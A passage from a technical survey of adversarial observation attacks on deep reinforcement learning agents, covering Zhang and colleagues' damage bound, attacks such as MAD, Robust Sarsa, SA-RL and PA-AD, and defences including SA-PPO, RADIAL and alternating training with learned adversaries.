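Exact solutions do not scale. On randomly generated games, the computing time grew by a factor of 20 to 30 for every two additional steps. Under the two reductions, the attacker can use any standard learning algorithm, but the agent has to solve a problem that exact methods can handle only in small cases. For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step.

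### A perfect policy that still fails

The fragility of trained agents does not come only from neural networks, although image classifiers make similar mistakes. The 2021 paper gives an example without a network. An agent moves through a grid towards a target worth +1, which ends the game, and loses 1 whenever it hits a trap. Zhang and colleagues stored the policy in a table and calculated it exactly with policy iteration, a standard method for small problems. Without an attacker, the agent walks straight to the target.

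Zhang and colleagues then let an attacker report any of the four neighbouring cells in place of the true one, and solved the attacker's decision process from the previous reduction. The agent repeatedly ran into a trap and never reached the target. They gave its reward as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted total, because the discounted return cannot fall below −10 with their discount factor of 0.9.

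The table contains no approximation errors, so the weakness lies in the policy itself. It treats each report as correct, even though the report could be one cell off. Zhang and colleagues distinguished this intrinsic weakness from weakness in the function approximator, where the network errs on an observation that still contains the right information. They then gave the same grid to a POMDP solver, which found a controller with eight memory states that collected almost the full reward. The solver had the attacker's strategy as input, and the attacker did not adapt to the new controller, so the result shows that memory can defeat that particular attacker but does not give the controller's worst-case reward.

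A task can have the intrinsic kind of weakness only if the perturbation sets of different states overlap. If they don't, an ideal agent could always recover the true state, and only misreading the observation can do harm. At a budget of 1/255, two Atari screens can be confused only if no pixel differs by more than two brightness steps. Moving the ball in Pong changes some pixels far more than that, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the weakness of Atari agents probably comes mainly from the network. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so the perturbation sets of neighbouring states always overlap and some ambiguity is unavoidable, although nearby states often require nearly the same action.

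### How much can an attack cost?

The last of the 2020 results relates the damage from an attack to how far the attacker can shift the agent's action probabilities. It measures the shift by the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance between $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)$ over all states $s$ and all allowed observations $\hat s$. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5 states that

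$$\max_s \left\{ V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s) \right\} \le \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value.

A short argument shows where such a bound comes from. Call the largest loss in any state $D$. In a given state, the attacker first distorts the current action. Action values lie between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $+R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so shifting a share $\delta$ of the probability costs at most $2\delta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The attack then continues from the next state, where it costs at most $D$, discounted by $\gamma$. Therefore

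$$D \le \frac{2\delta R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad D \le \frac{2\delta R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a single bad action can affect all later rewards, and the other because the attacker can perturb the observation at every step.

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this gives a constant of $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$, while Theorem 5 gives $19{,}802\,R_{\max}$. The theorem's constant is slightly too small because the proof adapts an older bound by Achiam and colleagues and drops a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term. The one percent difference hardly matters for a constant this large. Values range from $-100\,R_{\max}$ to $+100\,R_{\max}$, so no attack can lower the value by more than $200\,R_{\max}$. The theorem therefore gives a tighter limit only when $\delta$ is below about 0.01.

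This condition is very strict. A deterministic policy meets it only if the attacker cannot change the action in any state, because a single changed action makes $\delta$ equal to 1. A PPO agent that samples from a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation meets it only if the attacker can move the average action by no more than about 2.5 percent of that standard deviation. Because $\delta$ is a maximum over all states, one state that the agent almost never visits can make the bound useless.

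A better proof could not tighten the bound in Theorem 5 much without further assumptions. Imagine a task that gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent's first wrong action and −1 per step after that. If the attacker can raise the chance of a wrong action from zero to one percent at each step, the agent's value falls from 100 to about −0.5. The bound allows a loss of about 200, only twice the actual loss. In a game where a mistake causes only a moment's delay, the actual loss would be far smaller, but the bound would not reflect this because it depends on the task only through the largest reward and the discount factor. The robustness bounds in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) still use the same maximum distance.

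Theorem 5 does give a reason to train agents whose action probabilities change little within $B(s)$. If the probabilities do not change at all, the attacker can do no damage, and reducing $\delta$ lowers the upper bound on the damage. The theorem does not certify a trained agent whose $\delta$ is 0.1 or 0.5, or determine how strongly to penalise change. It also compares a policy's performance under attack only with the same policy's performance without one, so the agent that always stays in $S_1$ loses nothing because it has no reward to lose.

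In the gridworld, the two aims conflict. The agent may observe a neighbouring cell instead of its true one, so $\delta = 0.01$ would limit the difference in action probabilities between cells ten steps apart to 0.1, and the agent could hardly steer around a trap.

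## How attackers of sequential decisions work

Theorem 5 sets no useful limit for most trained agents, so researchers judge a defence by the reward an agent still earns under attack. The strength of the attack is therefore crucial. On the simulated robots, three attacks use gradients to compute a perturbation for one time step at a time: the critic-based attack, maximal action difference (MAD) and Robust Sarsa (RS). Two stronger attacks, the learned adversary and PA-AD, use reinforcement learning to train a second network that plans the perturbations over a whole episode.

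### Following a value function

The critic-based attack goes back to Pattanaik and colleagues. The attacker searches $B(s)$ for an observation that makes the agent take an action with a low estimated value in the true state. The search moves in small steps, as in PGD:

$$\hat s^{k+1} = \Pi_{B}\left(\hat s^{k} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\hat s^k}\, Q(s, \pi(\hat s^{k}))\right)\right).$$

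Here $Q$ is the critic that DDPG trained alongside the policy. Its first argument stays at $s$ because the environment is still in state $s$. Pattanaik and colleagues had instead followed the gradient of $Q(\hat s, \pi(\hat s))$, which also depends on the value of actually being in $\hat s$. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues corrected this and found that the attack became more successful.

The attack follows the critic's gradient, which points in a useless direction if the critic's estimates are inaccurate or jump when the action barely changes. The attack then fails even though a harmful perturbation exists. The agent doesn't use its critic during play, so two agents with identical policies could get different robustness scores just because one has a worse critic.

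PPO agents have no $Q(s,a)$, so attackers have used $V(\hat s)$ instead. This is the wrong target, for the reason given in the discussion of retraining. Suppose the false observation shows a walking robot tipping forward. $V$ is low for that observation, but the agent responds by putting a foot out, which may do little harm if the robot is actually upright. In the 2020 tests, this attack lowered the Walker2d reward only from 4,620 to 4,589. Random noise did more damage, lowering it to 4,480. On Humanoid, the agent scored slightly higher under attack than without it.

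### Changing the action as much as possible

MAD, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no critic at all. The attacker looks for the observation that changes the agent's action distribution the most. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is easier to compute than the total variation distance and limits how large that distance can be. For a PPO agent whose Gaussian has mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the attacker solves

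$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\ \left(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\right).$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to joints where the agent's actions are very random. At the starting point $\hat s = s$, the objective is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. To move away from this point, the attacker adds random noise to each gradient step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

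A large change in action is not always harmful. MAD maximises the kind of change that Theorem 5 uses to set an upper bound on the damage, but the actual damage can be far below that bound. In the 2020 tests, MAD cut the reward on Humanoid from 5,271 to 1,140, but on Walker2d only from 4,620 to 4,469.

An attacker can also run MAD without access to the agent's network. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested this "snooping" attack by training an imitator on 100 episodes of an agent's states and actions. They computed perturbations on the imitator and applied them to the real agent's observations. On HalfCheetah, the attack lowered the reward from 7,117 to 1,637, similar to the 1,836 under MAD with network access. On Ant, it was much weaker than MAD with network access.

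### Robust Sarsa: a new critic for a fixed policy

RS, also from the 2020 paper, returns to the critic-based attack but replaces the critic. The policy no longer changes once training is over, so the attacker can record the agent at play and learn $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ from scratch. The method takes its name from Sarsa, an older algorithm that learns from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action. Zhang and colleagues trained the new critic to minimise

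$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \left[r_i + \gamma Q_\theta(s_i',a_i') - Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \left(Q_\theta(s_i,\hat a) - Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\right)^2.$$

The first sum penalises violations of the Bellman equation, and the second penalises a critic whose estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly. $B(a_i)$ is a small box around the action the agent took, for example 0.05 in each direction when actions run from 0 to 1. The weight $\lambda$ sets how smooth the critic must be. Convex relaxation gives an upper bound on the inner maximum, and the box grows gradually during training. The attacker then uses the trained critic in the same gradient search as before.

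The smoothing matters because the recordings contain mostly actions close to the agent's usual choice. A network fitted to them can have sharp dips nearby that don't correspond to anything in the task, and a gradient search would lead straight to those dips. Zhang and colleagues compared critics trained with and without the second sum. On Hopper, the attack left an undefended PPO agent with a reward of 2,757 without smoothing and 779 with it. For a DDPG agent balancing an inverted pendulum, the unsmoothed critic left the reward at 1,000 out of 1,000, while the smoothed one cut it to 92.

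Humanoid was an exception. Attacks using the unsmoothed critic reduced the PPO agent's reward to 716, compared with 1,036 for the smoothed critic. Zhang and colleagues listed 884, from a combination of RS and MAD, as the "best attack" result for this agent, even though the 716 in their own experiments came from a stronger attack.

RS also has a weakness that smoothing cannot remove: the attacker chooses each perturbation as if it were the last, because $Q^{\pi}$ is the return the agent can expect if it follows $\pi$ on true observations from the next step on. Suppose an agent loses 5 points if it takes one wrong turn, and 1 point if it takes another that leads along the edge of a cliff. An undisturbed agent would walk along the edge safely, so the second turn lowers $Q^{\pi}$ by only 1 point, and RS causes the 5-point mistake instead. An attacker who planned ahead would send the agent along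 the cliff, then perturb the next observation to make it fall.

### Training a second agent to attack

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues built the learned adversary, which plans ahead, using the reduction described in the previous section, which treats a fixed agent as part of the attacker's environment. Later papers call the method SA-RL. At each time step, the adversary's network receives the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$. The program adds $\Delta$ to $s$ and clips the result to $B(s)$. After the agent acts, the adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward. After each batch of steps, PPO updates the adversary to make perturbations that lower the agent's reward more likely.

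PPO also trains a value function for the adversary that estimates the agent's losses if the attack continues, so its estimates would reflect the danger of the cliff. The attacker doesn't need gradients from the agent, but it must see the true state and the reward, and it must train a new adversary for each agent.

Training an attacker is as unreliable as training any other agent, so Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers against each agent, varying the learning rate and other settings. They reported the agent's lowest reward against any of them. They tried 30 settings for the RS attack.

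### PA-AD: choosing the action first

SA-RL has to learn a perturbation for every number in the observation. A robot such as Hopper has 11, but the usual Atari input has 28,224, and trial and error in that many dimensions is impractically slow. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by having the attacker learn which action to cause, out of at most 18 in Atari, instead of which pixels to change.

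Their attack, PA-AD, has two parts. The "director" is a network trained by reinforcement learning on the agent's negated reward. It looks at the true state and names a target action $\hat a$. The "actor" (unrelated to the actor in DDPG) does no learning. It uses the gradients of the agent's network to find an observation that induces the target. For an agent that always takes its top-rated action, it solves

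$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\ \left(\pi(\hat a \mid \hat s) - \max_{a \neq \hat a} \pi(a \mid \hat s)\right),$$

which is positive when the agent prefers $\hat a$ to everything else. For a robot, it minimises the distance between the agent's action and the target. In practice, Sun and colleagues used a single FGSM step for this search.

In principle, the smaller search does not weaken the attack, because two false observations that lead to the same action do the same damage. If the actor cannot induce the target action, the agent takes a different one, and the director learns from the resulting reward that this target is a poor choice in that state. When the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that shifting them this far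 in some direction is always enough for an optimal attack.

They compared the two learned attacks on Atari, giving each the same number of training steps. At a budget of 0.0002 on Pong, PA-AD reduced a DQN agent's score from 21 to −21, while SA-RL reduced it only to 20. At 0.0005 on Road Runner, PA-AD reduced the score from 46,278 to 0, while SA-RL reduced it only to 43,615. On most of the games, SA-RL did hardly better than random noise. PA-AD's lead over simpler gradient attacks was sometimes small. On Seaquest, it left the DQN agent with 2,304 points, and a version of Huang and colleagues' attack with momentum left the agent with 2,337. The Pong budget is a twentieth of one brightness step, so the attacker would again have to write directly into the network's input.

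### Results on undefended PPO agents

The table gives the average reward of undefended PPO agents over 50 episodes, at the budgets listed in the first section. All rows except the last come from the 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues. The last row, PA-AD, comes from Sun and colleagues, who used the same setting.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
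| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Critic-based | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| RS | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

The critic-based attack did less damage than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On Ant, the agent kept at least 87 percent of its reward under both, so it would have looked fairly robust if tested only against these two, but the Robust Sarsa (RS) attack cut its reward by 95 percent.

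RS more or less stopped the HalfCheetah and Ant robots, which left them with little reward, whereas SA-RL made their rewards negative. A robot has to travel backwards to lose hundreds of points, and Zhang and colleagues' images of the two tasks show it doing so under SA-RL. The attacker has no access to the motors, so the backward movement must come from the agent's own policy, which responds to a long series of slightly false observations with a coordinated series of wrong actions. The attacker has thus gained some control over where the robot goes, which is worse than stopping it.

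The rewards on Hopper and Walker2d stay positive partly because an episode ends when the robot falls, and the robot earns a small bonus for every step before that. An attacker can make the robot fall early but has little time to make it walk backwards, so a positive attack reward on these tasks does not mean the agent resisted better.

### What a measured attack reward proves

An agent's reward under any allowed attack is an upper bound on its worst-case reward, and a stronger attack lowers that bound. On Hopper, the PA-AD attack lowered it from 636 to 160.

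With perfect training, SA-RL and PA-AD would both find the optimal adversary and produce the same reward. Their results differ on all four tasks, so at least one of them missed the optimum on each. On Ant, SA-RL left the agent's reward at least 1,700 points above the true worst case. On HalfCheetah, where the observation has only 17 numbers and SA-RL's search is easier, PA-AD left it at least 300 points above. The results don't show how far the better attack was from the optimum on either task.

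Chance has a smaller effect. The bound applies to an attacker's true average, and picking the lowest of 100 to 200 results favours adversaries whose 50 test episodes happened to go badly for the agent. For SA-RL on Ant, the standard error is about 60 points, far smaller than the gaps between attacks.

More seriously, an attacker can settle on a mediocre strategy. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* that SA-RL explores poorly because it only adds random noise to its own outputs. Their attack, IMAP, gives the adversary a bonus for exploring, such as for leading the agent into states far from those it has already visited. IMAP reduces the weight of this bonus whenever the attack gets worse. It doesn't use the agent's training reward, which an outsider would rarely know, but only whether the agent completed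 its task.

Zheng and colleagues tried both attacks on a defended Walker2d agent that had learned to keep its body low. SA-RL could not make it fall or slow down, but IMAP made it lean forward and fall. They had restricted SA-RL to the same task-completion signal as IMAP, so the comparison understates what SA-RL can do with the full reward. It still shows that an agent that survives one learned attacker can have a weakness that another attacker finds within the same budget.

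Only a certificate could guarantee a minimum total reward under the worst attack, and certifying a total reward is much harder than certifying a single action. For a PPO agent, convex relaxation gives a bound on how far an attacker can move the action, but turning that into a bound on lost reward also requires bounds on the robot's physics. For a DQN agent with $n$ uncertified steps and $m$ possible actions at each, a full check could require following $m^n$ action sequences. With two possible actions at each of 50 steps, that is about $10^{15}$ sequences.

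## Penalising abrupt changes of action

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used Theorem 5 to design a training method that limits how much an agent's action probabilities change within $B(s)$. They added a penalty, the smoothness regularizer, to the loss of an ordinary learning algorithm. The penalty grows with the largest change in action that an attacker could cause within the budget. They called the resulting algorithms SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN, where "SA" stands for "state-adversarial".

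Unlike in retraining, the agent acts on true observations throughout. Perturbed observations are used only in the penalty, which compares the policy's output for $\hat s$ with its output for $s$. The attack therefore cannot distort the value estimates or make a robot fall during training. Fischer and colleagues' student network had a similar advantage on Atari, but the penalty also works for continuous actions.

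### The penalty for PPO

As in the MAD attack, the KL divergence stands in for the total variation distance of Theorem 5, which it bounds from above:

$$D_{TV}(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s))}.$$

For two Gaussian policies over $n$ action coordinates, with means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_{\hat s}$ and covariances $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$, the KL divergence has an exact formula:

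$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{|\Sigma_{\hat s}|}{|\Sigma_s|} + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}\Sigma_s) - n + (\mu_{\hat s}-\mu_s)^\top \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1} (\mu_{\hat s}-\mu_s)\right].$$

In these PPO agents, only the mean depends on the observation, and the covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every state. The logarithm is then zero, the trace equals $n$ and cancels the $-n$, and only the last term remains. Adding it up over the states in the agent's recent play gives the penalty

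$$\mathcal{R}_{PPO}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} (\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)).$$

SA-PPO minimises the usual PPO loss plus $\kappa\,\mathcal{R}_{PPO}$. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much reward the agent gives up for a smoother policy.

Suppose the observation is a single number, the mean action is $\mu(s) = 4s$ and the standard deviation is 0.3. If the attacker can shift the observation by up to 0.075, as on Hopper, it can move the mean by 0.3, or one standard deviation, and the KL divergence is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1^2 = 0.5$. If the slope is 1 instead of 4, the mean moves by only a quarter of a standard deviation, and the divergence is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.25^2 = 0.031$. Cutting the slope by a factor of 4 cuts the penalty by a factor of 16, so the penalty acts mostly on the steepest parts of the policy.

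These divergences imply total variation distances of at most 0.5 and 0.125, and the exact distances are 0.38 and 0.10. Even the gentler policy's distance is about ten times the 0.01 at which Theorem 5 starts to limit the damage. SA-PPO also departs from the theorem by replacing the maximum over all states with a sum over visited ones. A sum is much easier to optimise, but a state that the agent rarely visits hardly affects it, however sharply the policy changes there.

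### Searching for the worst observation

To compute the penalty, the program must find the $\hat s$ in $B(s)$ that changes the action most. Gradient ascent from the true state $s$ stalls, as it does in the MAD attack, which maximises the same quantity. In the example with slope 4, that quantity is $\tfrac12 \cdot 16(\hat s - s)^2/0.09$. Its derivative, about $178(\hat s - s)$, is zero at $\hat s = s$, so the search stays at $s$, the only point in the box where the attack has no effect.

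Second derivatives would show which way to go, but they are expensive to compute. One of the two cheaper remedies is the Langevin method used in MAD, which adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ to each step:

$$\hat s^{k+1} = \Pi_B\left(\hat s^k + \eta_k \nabla_{\hat s} \mathcal{R}_s(\hat s^k) + \sqrt{2\eta_k/\beta_k}\;\xi\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_s$ is the quantity inside the maximum, $\eta_k$ is the step size, and a larger $\beta_k$ means less noise. (The paper prints a minus sign before the gradient, which would make the search decrease $\mathcal{R}_s$.) Once the noise has moved $\hat s$ by 0.01 in the example, the derivative is about 1.8 and points away from $s$. Zhang and colleagues found ten steps sufficient for PPO and used five for DDPG. The search can still end at a lower local maximum and miss a worse observation elsewhere in the box. Training then reduces an underestimate of the true maximum,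 and the agent may remain vulnerable to that observation.

Their other remedy, convex relaxation, errs in the opposite direction because it computes an upper bound on the change over the whole box, which training then minimises. A small bound guarantees a small change, but a loose one penalises changes that no observation in the box can cause. If the attacker in the example can move the mean by 0.3 but the bound is 0.45, the penalty is 1.125 instead of 0.5. The relaxation that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network, as Fischer and colleagues did, but its bounds are so loose that other groups had reported unstable training. Zhang and colleagues combined it with a tighter method that takes a few times as long as running the network once.

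They also introduced the penalty gradually. For PPO, the budget rose from zero to its full value over the first three quarters of training. DDPG trained without the penalty for its first million steps, half the total. The penalty adds computation, but this matters less in many of the robot tasks, where the policy network is small and the simulation takes up most of the computing time. It matters more on Atari, where an ordinary DQN agent took about 15 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 40 hours when gradient search was used to compute the penalty and 50 when convex relaxation was used.

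### The penalties for DDPG and DQN

A DDPG policy gives a single action for each observation. If a perturbation changes that action by even a millionth, the two action distributions have nothing in common and their total variation distance is 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagined adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the action. For small changes, the distance is then proportional to how far the action moves, which leads to the penalty

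$$\mathcal{R}_{DDPG}(\theta) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \|\pi_\theta(s)-\pi_\theta(\hat s)\|_2.$$

(The $\pi$ under the root is the number 3.14.... Under the definition of total variation in Theorem 5, the constant should be half as large, but the weight $\kappa$ absorbs the difference.) The distance is not squared here, so reducing the slope from 4 to 1 divides this penalty by only 4. The theory does not determine $\kappa$. Zhang and colleagues searched for values between 0.1 and 3 for the inverted pendulum and Reacher, and between 30 and 1,000 for the other robots.

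For DQN, the total variation distance is 0 if the chosen action stays the same and 1 if it changes, which gives no gradient to train on. SA-DQN therefore penalises the gap between action values. If $a^*$ is the top-rated action in the true state, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}_{DQN}(\theta) = \sum_s \max\left\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\left[Q_\theta(\hat s,a) - Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*)\right],\; -c\right\},$$

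where $c$ is a small positive constant. Suppose $c = 0.05$ and the most harmful observation gives $a^*$ a value of 9.6 and another action 9.7. The penalty is then 0.1, and training pushes the two values apart. Once $a^*$ leads by at least 0.05 on every allowed observation, the penalty stays at −0.05 and has no further effect. A function that goes flat in this way is called a hinge loss.

The gradient of the gap is generally not zero at the true state, so ordinary PGD can search for the worst observation. Convex relaxation is the alternative, as before. The Q network still learns its values from true observations, with no penalty for the first quarter of training.

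### The results of 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested each agent over 50 episodes, using the same attacks as in their tests of retraining. They used ten steps of PGD for the games and the most damaging of five attacks for the robots. "Gradient search" means PGD for the games and the Langevin method for the robots.

| Task (algorithm) | No defence: natural / attack | Penalty by gradient search: natural / attack | Penalty by convex relaxation: natural / attack |
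|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (PPO) | 3,168 / 733 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d (PPO) | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| Ant (DDPG) | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Hopper (DDPG) | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| Walker2d (DDPG) | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |
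| Inverted pendulum (DDPG) | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Pong (DQN) | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway (DQN) | 34 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist (DQN) | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

The penalty raised the reward under attack in every row, and on these robots it avoided the collapse in natural reward that retraining had caused. Humanoid gained the most, rising from 884 to 6,074 under attack, which is more than the undefended agent earned without an attack. Hopper gained far less, and both its SA-PPO agents still lost at least 60 percent of their reward. Stronger attacks have since lowered several of the robot figures.

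Each PPO row describes a single agent. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper by Zhang and colleagues, objected in a published review that the submission did not report how much results varied between runs. The published version reports this variation for the robots. Zhang and colleagues trained and attacked at least 15 PPO agents per method, and the median and both quartiles of the reward under attack were higher with the penalty than without it. Each DDPG row shows the agent with median robustness out of 11. For the Atari agents, the paper gives only the variation between episodes.

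On the robots, neither way of computing the penalty was consistently better. Gradient search gave the more robust agent in all three PPO tasks, although it offers no guarantee. On Atari, convex relaxation did at least as well in every game and also allowed certification. For Pong and Freeway, Zhang and colleagues could prove that no perturbation within the budget would change any action in the test episodes, which also certifies the final score, at least from the starting positions tested. They could certify 98.4 percent of actions on BankHeist but only 47.5 percent on Road Runner, where fifty steps of PGD still didn't lower the agent's score of about 44,600. The agents trained with PGD had no certified actions in any game, even in Pong, where the attack never made them lose a point.

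For DDPG, the certificate only limits how far the action can move, and a small change in action can still cause a large loss of reward. On Hopper, where each motor command runs from −1 to 1, the penalty cut the average certified distance from 2.61 to 0.05, but the attack still reduced the reward by more than 60 percent. On the inverted pendulum, the bound was much weaker, at 0.79, yet none of the five attacks reduced the reward. The certified distances are averages, so a few Hopper states may allow larger changes, and the pendulum bound may be loose. Still, a hopping robot can probably fall because of errors that a pendulum controller would correct at the next step.

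### Variants: SR2L, RADIAL and Lipschitz networks

The penalty was not new. Another reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues called it identical to virtual adversarial training, a 2015 method that penalises changes in a classifier's output when its input changes slightly. The reviewer would have preferred a comparison of several such smoothing methods in reinforcement learning. In the published paper, Zhang and colleagues cite the older method and argue that Theorem 5 gives a reason to use this kind of penalty on an agent. In 2020, Shen and colleagues also applied virtual adversarial training to continuous control, in a method called SR2L. According to Zhang and colleagues, SR2L was meant to improve generalisation, not resistance to an attacker.

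The smoothness regulariser penalises all changes of action alike, even harmless or helpful ones. RADIAL (Oikarinen et al., 2021) bounds the training loss itself. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes its version for PPO. Convex relaxation first gives lower and upper bounds on each coordinate of the mean action that an attacker could cause. PPO's loss depends on how likely the policy is to repeat an action it took, and on the action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected. RADIAL computes this loss for the worst mean within the bounds. If the advantage is positive, the worst mean is the one farthest from the action, which makes a good action as unlikely as possible. Otherwise, it is the nearest one, which makes a bad action as likely as possible.

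In the earlier example with slope 4, suppose the mean in the true state is 0, so the attacker can move it anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3, and the agent sampled the action 0.15. If this action was better than expected, RADIAL places the mean at −0.3, where the action is 37 percent as likely as in the true state. If it was worse than expected, RADIAL places the mean at 0.15, where the action is 13 percent more likely than in the true state. SA-PPO would assign a penalty of 0.5 in both cases.

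RADIAL multiplies this effect by the advantage, so states where all actions are about equally good contribute little to the loss. But PPO estimates the advantage from play without an attacker, so an action can get a high estimate even if it is safe only when the next observation is unperturbed. The bounds can also be pessimistic, because each coordinate has its own interval and there may be no single observation for which all coordinates reach their limits at once.

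Lipschitz-constrained networks limit the slope by design rather than with a penalty. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. If no layer can enlarge a change, the whole network can't either, and multiplying its output by $L$ gives a network with constant $L$. Under a perturbation budget of $\epsilon$, each output moves by at most $L\epsilon$, so an agent that picks the action with the highest output will keep its choice if that output leads the others by more than $2L\epsilon$. SortRL (2023) uses such a network for its policy and measures changes in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

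This limit holds in every state, including those the agent never visited in training, and it requires no search for the worst observation. A penalty guarantees nothing outside the states where someone has checked the result. But a penalty can let the policy change more sharply in a few places than a fixed $L$ would allow, if enough reward depends on it. In 2019, Russo and Proutiere tried a compromise, a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, but only for DQN.

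### States that need a sharp response

A third reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues asked what would happen if a good policy had to change sharply between neighbouring states. For example, a car heading for a tree should steer fully left (−1) if it is slightly left of centre and fully right (+1) if it is slightly right. If the slope of the policy can't exceed 1, the switch from −1 to +1 takes at least two units of position, and a car in the middle of that range drives straight into the tree. Whether the penalty prevents the sharp turn depends on $\kappa$ and on how often the car meets a tree, because the penalty grows with every visit to such a state.

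The penalty also gives every visited state the same weight, even though a wrong action is harmless in some states and ends the episode in others. If a robot spends 1 percent of its time at the edge of a cliff, those states make up only 1 percent of the terms in the sum, although nearly all of the possible damage occurs there. WocaR-RL, a later method, multiplies the penalty in each state by an estimate of how much reward the agent could lose by taking the worst action there.

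The penalty also does not account for how small errors add up over time. Andam and colleagues list SA-PPO's penalty and RADIAL as methods that need no extra experience or networks but ignore long-term effects. This matters less for agents with a few discrete actions. If no perturbed observation can change the agent's choice in any state, as in the certified Pong episodes, an attacker gains nothing by planning ahead. But perturbing a robot's observations always shifts its actions a little, and an attacker can try to combine many small shifts.

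The 2020 results already show that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. A reviewer asked why the defended agents did worse against RS than against MAD, which maximises exactly what the penalty minimises. On Hopper, MAD reduced the reward of the SA-PPO agent trained with convex relaxation only from 3,704 to 3,443, while RS reduced it to 1,236. Training had limited both attacks to small changes of action, but only RS selected among these by the estimated loss of reward.

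A stronger penalty should further limit how much an attacker can change the agent's actions, but it can also lower the agent's natural reward. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Hopper. They normally chose the penalty's weight, $\kappa$, by trying values from one millionth to 1, training 21 agents at each value and keeping the value whose median agent earned the most under its worst attack. For Hopper this was 0.03, and the resulting agent had a natural reward of 3,705. With $\kappa = 1$, the natural reward fell to 1,436. The agent did not do as well under attack at any of the weights they plotted as the best Hopper agents trained against a learned adversary.

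Their explanation is that the penalty makes the network less sensitive but does not correct the intrinsic weakness of a policy that acts on every observation as if it were accurate. The Hopper test fits this explanation but does not prove it, because too strong a penalty could also stop the robot from reacting when it starts to tip over.

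## Training the agent and a learned attacker in turn

Earlier retraining methods relied on gradient attacks that were weak or badly aimed, and the smoothness penalty does not teach an agent to plan for misleading observations. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues addressed both problems by training the agent against their learned adversary, SA-RL. They trained the two networks in turn because an adversary trained against one version of the agent is soon out of date. They called the method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA).

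### One round of ATLA

Both networks start untrained, and every round has four steps:

1. With the attacker frozen, the pair plays a batch of time steps. The program records the perturbed observation $\hat s_t$, the agent's action, the reward and the next perturbed observation.
2. PPO updates the agent to earn more reward.
3. With the agent frozen, the pair plays a second batch. The program records the true state $s_t$, the perturbation $\Delta_t$, the negated reward and the next true state.
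4. PPO updates the attacker to cost the agent more reward.

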